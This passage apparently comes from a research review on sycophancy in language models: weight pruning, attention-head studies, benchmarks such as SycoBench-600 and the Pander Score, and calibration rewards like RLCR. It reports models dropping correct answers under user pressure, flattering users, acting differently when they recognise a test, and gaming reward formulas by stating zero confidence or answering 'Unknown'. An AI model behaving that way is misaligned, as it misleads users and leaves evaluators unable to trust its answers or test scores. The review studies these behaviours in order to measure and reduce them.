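Differences between models could also come from their leads, since a very confident model will resist everybody. To hold this constant, the researchers changed one model at a time, for example by instructing it not to be overly agreeable. Changes that made a model follow the user less usually made it follow credible sources less too. The two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two open ones).

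### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Two behaviours can be correlated without sharing a cause inside the model. Shapira and colleagues therefore removed some of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that support sycophancy, and checked whether updating from reliable sources also changed. They used small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 8 and 7 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers collected 512 prompts on which it had given up a correct answer. In half, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the rest the user only doubted the right one. They estimated how setting each weight $w$ to zero would change the model's loss $\ell$, which is higher when the model finds its recorded reply less likely:

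$$\text{predicted change in loss}=-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.02, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.01 and make the sycophantic reply slightly less likely. The weight's pruning score is the average of this estimated change in loss over the 512 prompts.

The researchers then computed a second score on 512 ordinary prompts, half of them factual questions with no user claim and half general instructions. This score measures how much removing each weight would disturb the model's normal replies in either direction. They protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest disturbance scores in each part of the network, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for pruning, about one weight in ten million. No prompt in either set mentioned a reliable source.

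On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama yielded 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

Updating from reliable sources weakened too. The next table gives the average shift toward a suggested answer, in log-odds, before and after the removal:

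| Model | Who suggests the answer | Right answer, after the model was wrong | Wrong answer, after the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | User | 5.91 → 2.95 | 5.59 → 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | Reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | User | 19.06 → 13.29 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reliable source | 24.86 → 18.72 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

Llama lost about half of its response to right suggestions but only 35–40% of its response to wrong ones, so the removal made it worse at telling the two apart. Qwen lost more of its response to wrong suggestions, which is a better result, but it also lost a considerable part of its response to right ones.

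Finally, the researchers repeated the selection with claims from reliable sources in place of the sycophancy prompts. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also among the original 1,000. Two random sets would share almost none, and weights selected for recalling facts shared 1% or less. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced about 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlap between the two behaviours is a little under half of the overlap between two sycophancy selections.

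Some of the shared weights might simply make an option more likely because the prompt mentions it, without weighing any claim. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, moved models toward B at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B. The comparison with factual recall can't rule out this explanation, because the recall questions contained no suggested answers.

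### Separate internal mechanisms

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that some of the shift goes beyond repeating a word. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran the same question with and without a user's wrong opinion. They then copied one head's activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see whether the right answer came back.

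In Llama 3.1, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12 of 32, several layers before the model settled on an answer. A small set of attention heads carried this information, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. Copying the user's words can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for instance "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

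When the user objected without naming an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original right answer, apparently suppressing it. The pruning experiment in the same Llama model fits this result. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced the effect of a named answer by 35–53%, but the effect of a bare objection by only 11–17%. In Qwen, it reduced both substantially.

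Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the heads that carry a user's opinion also carry an expert's, so their results could reflect either a mechanism specific to users or one that handles claims in general.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They used simple facts and arithmetic that the model knew, such as 18 − 12. For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the model's activations, much as in the work on hedging in reward models, and added it to the activations to see what changed.

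In the early layers of Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Adding the direction for mistaken agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1, where adding the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the kinds of agreement by 7.9.

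These results may not contradict the pruning experiment, which found that sycophancy and useful updating were hard to separate. What Vennemeyer and colleagues call genuine agreement isn't updating, because the user's claim matched the correct answer the model already had, leaving nothing to revise. Their directions may at least partly separate true replies from false ones. A model could also use the same early-layer weights to process anyone's claim and represent whether the claim is true only in later layers. That would explain both the shared weights and the similar directions in the early layers.

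The two studies' results on praise agree. Removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or on validation in personal advice. Llama's average rate of overly positive feedback was 49.4% before the removal and 49.9% after, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Making a model less likely to accept false claims, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, may therefore not reduce flattery.

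Language models differ in how similarly they represent giving in to users about facts and giving in about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), the directions for these two kinds of sycophancy were similar (a cosine of 0.84), and a classifier trained on one worked well on the other. In Llama 3.1, the directions were unrelated (−0.11), and the classifiers transferred poorly. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction found in one model will have the same side effects in another.

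### Is "social" the right word?

Shapira and colleagues argue that the usual view of models' deference puts too much emphasis on the user's approval. Their evidence weakens the idea that models agree as a tactic, but other results suggest that the user still has a special role. The deference may therefore still be social, even if models follow textbooks more readily than users and follow users just as much when no user is watching.

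The four commercial models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when it came from a neutral third party. This isn't conclusive evidence of deference, because the third-party prompts used sentences such as "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B." A user who passes on someone else's answer without endorsing it may doubt it, so the model has some reason to give it less weight.

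The effect of insistence is harder to explain as a response to evidence. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, "I insist the answer is B" influenced the small open models more than a professor's statement that the answer was B. Base models generally showed the same pattern, so preference training can't have created it, though the training may have strengthened it.

The clearest sign of a social influence comes from prompts in the pruning study in which the user only wished for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." Shapira and colleagues included them to check whether the effect of the pruning generalised. Before the pruning, Llama gave up 57.7% of its right answers to wishes, about as many as to statements of belief and doubt (57.4%). Qwen gave up 73.6% to wishes and 51.3% to the statements. A wish is almost no evidence about chemistry or geography, so weighing claims by how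 well supported they are would not produce this result. A desire to please isn't the only possible explanation, though, because these prompts also mention an option, and "Please let it be B" could pass for an instruction.

A habit learned from raters also doesn't need an audience, just as people who learned to say "thank you" to please their parents may say it when their parents aren't there. The audience experiment tests how the model responds to information about who is watching, not how it came to give users' claims so much weight.

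The two accounts are therefore compatible. Initial training could give a model a general mechanism for revising answers based on the prompt, and later training could increase the weight it gives to what users say. Such deference would be social in origin, even if the model never takes anyone's approval into account when it answers.

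## Measuring both traits in one evaluation

A model that ignored its users completely would have a reversal rate of zero, the best possible score on many tests of sycophancy. It would also keep every mistake that users tried to correct. The score would be the same whether or not the model had expressed any doubt.

A single sycophancy rate can combine changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones. The 2025 benchmark *SycEval* classified 58.19% of cases from ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as sycophantic. In about three quarters of these, or 43.52% of all cases, the model changed to a right answer. In the rest, 14.66% of all cases, it changed to a wrong one.

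### What a reversal rate leaves out

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models with about 760,000 short replays. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from a user and a request to answer again. In a control, they deleted the user's line and kept everything else the same, so the difference in reversal rates is the line's effect. Even in the control, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems.

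A model's score also depends heavily on the kind of message the user sends. On 240 moral scenarios, a user who stated the opposite opinion made GPT-5 mini reverse its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than the control did, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion added 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten models, the rankings from the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01.

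The arithmetic problems have right answers, so Huang and Zhang could also check whether the models moved toward or away from them. Under four of the six politely worded messages, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended on the right answer. Sonnet dropped wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing a calculation, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones.

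### SycoBench-600 and selectivity

Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tests whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones, which is called selectivity. The benchmark has 600 four-option questions in eight subjects. If the model's first answer is right, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority who disagrees, or suggests a particular wrong option. If the first answer is wrong, the user suggests the right one. Selectivity is the difference between two rates:

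$$S=U-F_w$$

Here $U$ is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a correct suggestion, and $F_w$ is the share of right answers that it drops after a wrong suggestion.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (*Wavering Oracles*, 2026) recalculated the results for Sinha's seven models from the published logs. They used 555 of the 600 questions, because the other 45 had ambiguous or duplicate options when the models answered them. They also ran three small models on all 600. The last column below gives the share of all trials in which the model first answered correctly and kept its answer under all three kinds of pressure.

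| Model | First answer right | Right answers dropped after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 | 81.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 | 28.5% |
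| GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 | 29.8% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 63.2% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 13.4 | 17.4% |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 | 16.2% |

SmolLM3 adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its selectivity is zero. A model that never changed an answer would also score zero, so evaluations need to report how often a model adopts right suggestions and how often it adopts wrong ones, as well as the difference between the two rates.

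GPT-4o mini's results show another gap in the formula. Nee and colleagues call the model resistant because it dropped only 3.9% of its right answers after a wrong suggestion. Yet it kept fewer than two in five of them under all three kinds of pressure. Doubt and appeals to authority must account for most of the losses, and the selectivity score includes neither.

The correction rate also gets harder to measure as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in only 78 of 1,665 trials, roughly 26 questions asked in three wordings each, so the 95% interval for its selectivity runs from 39.7 to 69.0 points. The newest models would get even fewer of these questions wrong, and those few would be unusually hard.

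A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model assesses suggestions well, either. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a model that yielded whenever it was unsure would correct many mistakes and keep many right answers without considering the user's suggestions. Conversely, a model that knew nothing about a subject couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, however sensibly it behaved.

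These tests also leave out users' reliability. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that testing only whether a model resists pressure and accepts corrections can't show whether it considers how reliable a source is. It adds cases in which the prompt states that the source is unreliable, and the model should reject the claim.

### The Pander Score

SycoBench-600 records only which option a model picks. In ordinary prose, a model can move toward a user's view without endorsing it, for instance by calling a false claim "debatable". *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this kind of movement.

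Their test has 349 propositions on seven subjects, such as how much daily social media use raises anxiety in teenagers. For each proposition, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash write 32 user prompts, some sceptical and some credulous, without giving new evidence. The model under test replies to each prompt. The two prompt-writing models then judge the credence (degree of belief) that each prompt and each reply expresses, estimating it from what someone who wrote the text would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true. If the two judges' estimates differ by more than 0.2, the researchers discard that item.

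For each proposition, the researchers fit a line between the two credences in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\alpha+\beta\,\log\frac{v}{1-v}+\text{error}$$

Here $v$ is the credence expressed in the prompt and $c$ the credence expressed in the reply. The slope $\beta$ measures how much $c$ changes with $v$, and the intercept $\alpha$ accounts for how plausible the proposition is to the model. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100.

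Suppose a model scores 28 and expresses 50% credence in a claim when the user seems neutral. If one user seems 20% sure of the claim and another 80% sure, its replies to them will express about 40% and 60% credence. For a claim that the model puts at 5%, its replies will express about 3% and 7%. With a score of 70, the figures are 27% and 73% for the first claim, and 2% and 12% for the second.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows six of the developers' flagship models in August 2026. In conversational prompts the user mostly wants an answer, and in instructional prompts the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted.

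| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models deferred more under instructions. Some of that could be ordinary helpfulness, since a student who asks for debating points in favour of school uniforms doesn't need a rebuttal. The researchers therefore kept only instructions for which a second pair of judges were both at least 90% certain that the truth mattered. A model can follow such an instruction and still be honest about the premise. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

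The judges agree fairly well with people. On samples from an earlier version of the test with eight models, the median correlation between the judges' scores and the human consensus was 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for prompts. On replies, the judges predicted the consensus better than an individual person did.

The rankings are more reliable than the scores. In conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of about zero is therefore an average across two sets of prompts on which it behaved differently, and another mix of prompts could move that score several points either way.

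Even a slope of zero wouldn't show that a model is calibrated. A model that expressed 99% credence in a false claim to sceptics and believers alike would have a slope of zero, but its confidence would be badly wrong. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test. Their data already contain much of the missing information, because the credence in each reply measures expressed confidence. Researchers could compare that credence with the truth on propositions with known answers.

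### How users' suggestions distort confidence estimates

A user's suggestion can also change how well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) studied this in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, using open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They added user suggestions to two tasks, answering questions and forecasting how conversations would end, and varied how often the suggestions were right and how sure the user claimed to be ("I am about 80% sure I am correct").

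They took two signals of confidence, the number a model stated and the probability of its answer's tokens, and turned each into a probability of being right by Platt scaling. This method fits a curve to a small set of answers already marked right or wrong:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=aZ+b$$

Here $Z$ is the raw signal, $P$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. The researchers then compared the Brier score with and without a suggestion.

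The estimates mostly became more accurate when users made suggestions, but this doesn't mean the models handled the suggestions well. Part of the improvement may have come from the models being wrong more often, because answers that are nearly always wrong are easy to assess. In the forecasting task, suggestions that were always wrong cut the models' accuracy by 21 to 45 points. If 10% of answers are right, giving each a 10% chance of being right yields a Brier score of 0.09, while the best constant estimate for answers that are right half the time yields 0.25.

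The exception was for users who expressed low confidence and were right as rarely as they claimed. When such a user said they were 20% sure, the models' confidence estimates got worse. The larger models generally deferred less to unsure users, so hedging a suggestion improved the answer but made the confidence estimate worse.

Sicilia and colleagues' correction, SyRoUP, fits a separate curve for each kind of user behaviour:

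$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=(a+a_u)\,Z+b+b_u$$

The subscript $u$ indicates whether the user made no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, an unsure suggestion or a confident one. Suppose the answers a model gives 80% token probability are right 75% of the time when the user suggests nothing, but 55% of the time after a confident suggestion. Ordinary Platt scaling would assign both groups the same probability, between 55% and 75%, while SyRoUP can assign 75% to the first group and 55% to the second.

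When users' stated confidence matched their accuracy, the correction helped modestly. In the forecasting task, the share of the variation in correctness that token probabilities explained rose from about −0.6% (slightly worse than always guessing the average) to 5.0%. When users' confidence didn't match their accuracy, the results were inconclusive. SyRoUP doesn't change the answer, so a model that has yielded to a wrong suggestion is still wrong, but the user gets a better warning. Users would rarely get that warning from what the model writes. In a sample of Qwen2's explanations, half of them written after a wrong suggestion, only 1.5% mentioned being influenced by one.

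### A joint protocol

None of these tests fully measures both traits. The protocol below combines their methods with others described earlier, and it is not a published benchmark.

1. Measure the model's doubt before any pushback, by sampling each question many times as MUSE does, and by asking for a confidence figure.
2. Select questions that the model first answers correctly and questions that it first gets wrong. Pair each with a right suggestion and, in a separate copy of the conversation, a wrong one.
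3. Vary evidence and pressure separately. Each suggestion comes alone, with insistence, with a checkable reason, and with both.
4. Run a control in which the model answers again without any message from the user.
5. Record the final answer, the confidence it expresses and its tone, for which the four-layer scheme for replies to challenges would serve.
6. Report selectivity, calibration error at each turn, and the effects of evidence and pressure, without adding them into one score.

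Measuring a model's doubt before challenging it shows where reversals are most common. In Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, a contrary opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25.5 points on average. The effect was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where the model's answers had been most divided, and 17.5 points on those where its answers had all agreed.

The second step has four combinations, and a good model should treat each differently:

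| | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Keep it and become somewhat surer | Keep it, unless already in serious doubt |
| **First answer wrong** | Usually switch | Stay unsure of both answers |

SycoBench-600 covers only the top right and bottom left. The bottom right is useful for identifying models that yield whenever they are unsure. Such a model would move from one wrong answer to another about as readily as from a wrong answer to the right one. Both cases use the same questions and first answers, so prior doubt can't explain any difference between them.

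The control is as necessary for measuring corrections as it is for measuring capitulations. When Huang and Zhang showed models an answer that the models themselves had given in only a minority of samples, most of the models often went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user wrote. Without a control, an evaluator would attribute those changes to the user.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* offers a ready design for separating evidence from pressure. It gave four small open models a note that supported the right answer, presented either as a reference ("Here is a reference note") or as the user's belief ("I think"). Qwen3 corrected an average of 53.7% of its wrong answers when the note was presented as a reference and 40.0% when it was presented as the user's belief. The other three models showed the same pattern. Prompts from Shapira and colleagues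 could extend the comparison to claims from friends and professors.

### Three invented models

Suppose researchers run the two SycoBench-600 conditions on three models, called Rigid, Pliant and Selective. Each model receives 100 wrong suggestions after correct answers and 100 correct suggestions after wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions accepted | Answers changed (of 200) | Selectivity (points) | Right at the end (of 200) |
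|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 5% | 10% | 15 | 5 | 105 |
| Pliant | 80% | 98% | 178 | 18 | 118 |
| Selective | 10% | 85% | 95 | 75 | 175 |

Rigid scores best on reversal rate, whether one counts all reversals or only those from right to wrong, but Selective scores best on selectivity and also ends with far more right answers.

Selectivity gives wrong and correct suggestions equal weight, though they may not be equally common. Compared with Rigid, Selective loses 5 more right answers per 100 wrong suggestions and corrects 75 more mistakes per 100 correct suggestions. Selective therefore ends up more accurate unless wrong suggestions outnumber correct ones by more than 15 to 1, which could happen with a model that is rarely wrong.

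Now add the confidence that each model expresses in its final answers:

| Model | Confidence expressed | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Rigid | 15% | 100 | 85 |
| Pliant | 95% | 200 | 82 |
| Selective | 99% | 200 | 25 |

Rigid is perfectly calibrated, while Selective has a calibration error of 11.5 points and Pliant has one of 36. A user who trusts confident answers and looks up the rest would accept 10 mistakes from Rigid, 25 from Selective and 82 from Pliant, but would have to look up 100 answers with Rigid. If a mistake is worse than about seven look-ups, Rigid is now the best model for this user. If the user can't look things up, Selective is still the best.

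Rigid expresses doubt well but doesn't act on it. On a four-option question, an answer with a 15% chance of being right can't be the best guess, because at least one of the other three must have a chance of 28% or more. Selective revises its answers sensibly but sounds certain of all of them. A developer who saw only one of the two tables would try to fix the wrong thing in one of these models.

### Errors by judges

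Scoring confidence and tone in free text usually requires a language model as judge, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) relays a concern that researchers typically don't validate such judges of sycophancy against human perception. Even random errors matter. If a judge misreads 10% of replies in each direction, a true acceptance rate $r$ appears as

$$0.1+0.8\,r$$

Rigid's 5% and 10% would then appear as 14% and 18%, and Selective's measured selectivity would fall from 75 points to 60. Systematic errors are worse. A judge that mistook apologies for concessions would penalise polite models in particular, and adding more conversations would not remove the bias.

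Forcing the model to reply with a single letter or word removes the need for judges, but it also prevents the model from expressing doubt in words. The format can also introduce its own bias. Huang and Zhang found that pressure often pushed models toward the word "no", whichever verdict "no" stood for. They asked half the time whether the action was wrong and half the time whether it was acceptable, which cancels much of the bias.

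### Tests that models can recognise

A model might behave better when it recognises a test, and questions with lettered options followed by "Are you sure?" are easy to recognise. Huang and Zhang cite LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026) that replays live usage so that models are less likely to recognise the test.

A model could also have learned to resist one familiar phrase without recognising that it is being tested. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", the same model agreed 48 points more often than with the neutral question. A test that used only "right?"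 would wrongly suggest that the model no longer defers to users. Parikh doesn't know what caused the resistance, but recommends changing the construction with each release of a test.

The neutral question needs equally careful wording. Adding "right?" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement by 19 points when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" and by 51 points in a version based on "Should I go with Luna?" Much of the difference arose because the model agreed with the second neutral question far more often, so its agreement could drop further.

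### Questions without answer keys

Where there is no right answer to check against, researchers can't compute selectivity or calibration, but they can still measure deference. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, nudge a model in opposite directions on the same question and compare the results:

$$S_{\text{SWAY}}=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged toward yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged toward no})+\tau}$$

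The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. A model that answers yes 80% of the time after one nudge and 40% after the other scores 0.30, and one whose answers don't change between nudges scores 0. On moral disputes from Reddit, where "yes" means the poster was in the wrong, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13.

The ratio gives different scores depending on which answer is counted. A fall in "yes" answers from 99% to 90% scores only 0.04, but the same shift counted in "no" answers is a rise from 1% to 10%, with a magnitude of 1. The log-odds used in the Pander Score give the same magnitude either way. Extreme scores also depend on $\tau$, which Bhalla and Gligorić set to one millionth. In one condition, Mistral scored 5.97, just below the maximum of about 6, and a few such results can dominate an average.

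On such questions, a joint test could combine opposite nudges with BASIL's comparison between a user's opinion and a stranger's. It would also need a check for stubbornness, since a model that gave everyone the same verdict would pass both parts. That check could change a fact that ought to matter. If a user complains that a friend missed her birthday dinner, the model's verdict shouldn't depend much on how angry she sounds, but it should change if she adds that the friend was in hospital.

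## Training models to state the confidence they should have

Developers can train a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. The model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, a program checks the answer, and a formula scores the confidence against the result. The choice of formula matters because an obvious one teaches models to claim certainty.

### Why the penalty is squared

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let the penalty be the squared gap between $q$ and the result, which is the Brier score for a single answer. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

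$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't contain $q$, so the stated confidence can't change it. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The table gives the average penalty for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and compares it with a penalty equal to the plain gap:

| Stated confidence | Squared gap | Plain gap |
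|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a model is scored on the plain gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), a model that is 70% sure gets its best average score by claiming to be certain. Squaring the gap makes the scoring rule proper, which is the statistical term for a rule under which honest reporting gives the best average score.

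A proper rule doesn't make the answers any good, however. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, which beats the 0.21 for an honest 70%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried training a model on the squared penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), therefore adds a point for a right answer. With $c=1$ for right and $c=0$ for wrong, the reward is

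$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a model that states its confidence honestly receives an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance and 0 for deliberate nonsense, so the model should give its best answer and state its confidence in that answer honestly.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over hypothetical users with different tolerances for error. Each user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence reaches some threshold $t$, and thresholds are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. If an accepted answer receives a reward of $2(1-t)$ when it is right and $-2t$ when it is wrong, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. A model that understates its confidence leads some users to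 reject answers that would have helped them, while overstating it leads some to accept answers less certain than they wanted.

If the squared penalty counts too much relative to correctness, a model can learn to give up on hard questions. When the penalty counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so giving up scores higher than trying. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Its accuracy on the hardest questions in one set was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a copy trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was almost zero. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This reply understates the ability of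 a model that could have answered some of those questions correctly, even though it may sound humble.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to reason, answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong, and then state a confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. The table compares this version with a copy rewarded only for right answers. Calibration error is in percentage points, and the last two columns average six sets of questions on other subjects.

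| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Training for calibration reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. A second version, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, had a calibration error of 10 points on mathematics, compared with 26 for training with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

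The stated confidence also became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right HotpotQA answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. For the copy trained only on correctness, the figure was 50%, which is chance.

The reward seems to have affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 9 points. When they told the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its error fell only from 37 to 34.

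An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the benefit varies between models. On HotpotQA, the same training reduced the error to 9 points for OLMo 2 but only to 23 for Qwen3 (8 billion parameters).

Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model could be too confident in several incompatible answers to the same question. They sampled multiple answers to each question and averaged the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer. On unfamiliar question sets, these averages often added to more than 100%. Such a model might state 70% confidence in Canberra and, if an objection led it to switch, 70% in Sydney.

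### Confidence that stays near the top

Several papers from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before any such training, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that a model tries, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% is right. After RLCR, Qwen3's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

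Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 30 times in 50, its correct replies get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. The researchers then balance the examples so that every level of confidence appears equally often. The model learns to imitate the reasoning in correct replies only, but it learns the confidence targets from all replies.

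Adding this stage reduced RLCR's calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. It also reduced the error of the other four reinforcement learning methods tested. When the model stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number, the error fell less, from 17.7 to 15.9 points on mathematics. That format is closer to how people talk, though it is still a label attached to an answer.

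In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They trained the first number toward the model's success rate over many attempts at the question, and the second toward whether that particular answer was right. On mathematics, this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 52.5% relative to the best method that asked only once, with accuracy within 2.1 points of the highest. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the largest in this group, the method also had the lowest calibration error of those compared, although other methods could match it on other measures.

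*CALIBER* is based on the idea that the right confidence depends on what the model has seen so far. A user's objection is also something the model has seen, so a natural extension would be to have the model state a third confidence estimate after the user replies.

The squared penalty may not be essential either. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage (roughly, how many questions a model can answer while keeping its errors below a limit). With these rewards, removing the squared penalty made little difference or helped.

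### Changing the reward model

RLCR needs questions with checkable answers, which most conversations lack. Leng and colleagues had shown that reward models favour high confidence scores whatever the quality of the reply. In an early attempt to correct this bias without an answer key, they proposed two methods, both named after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

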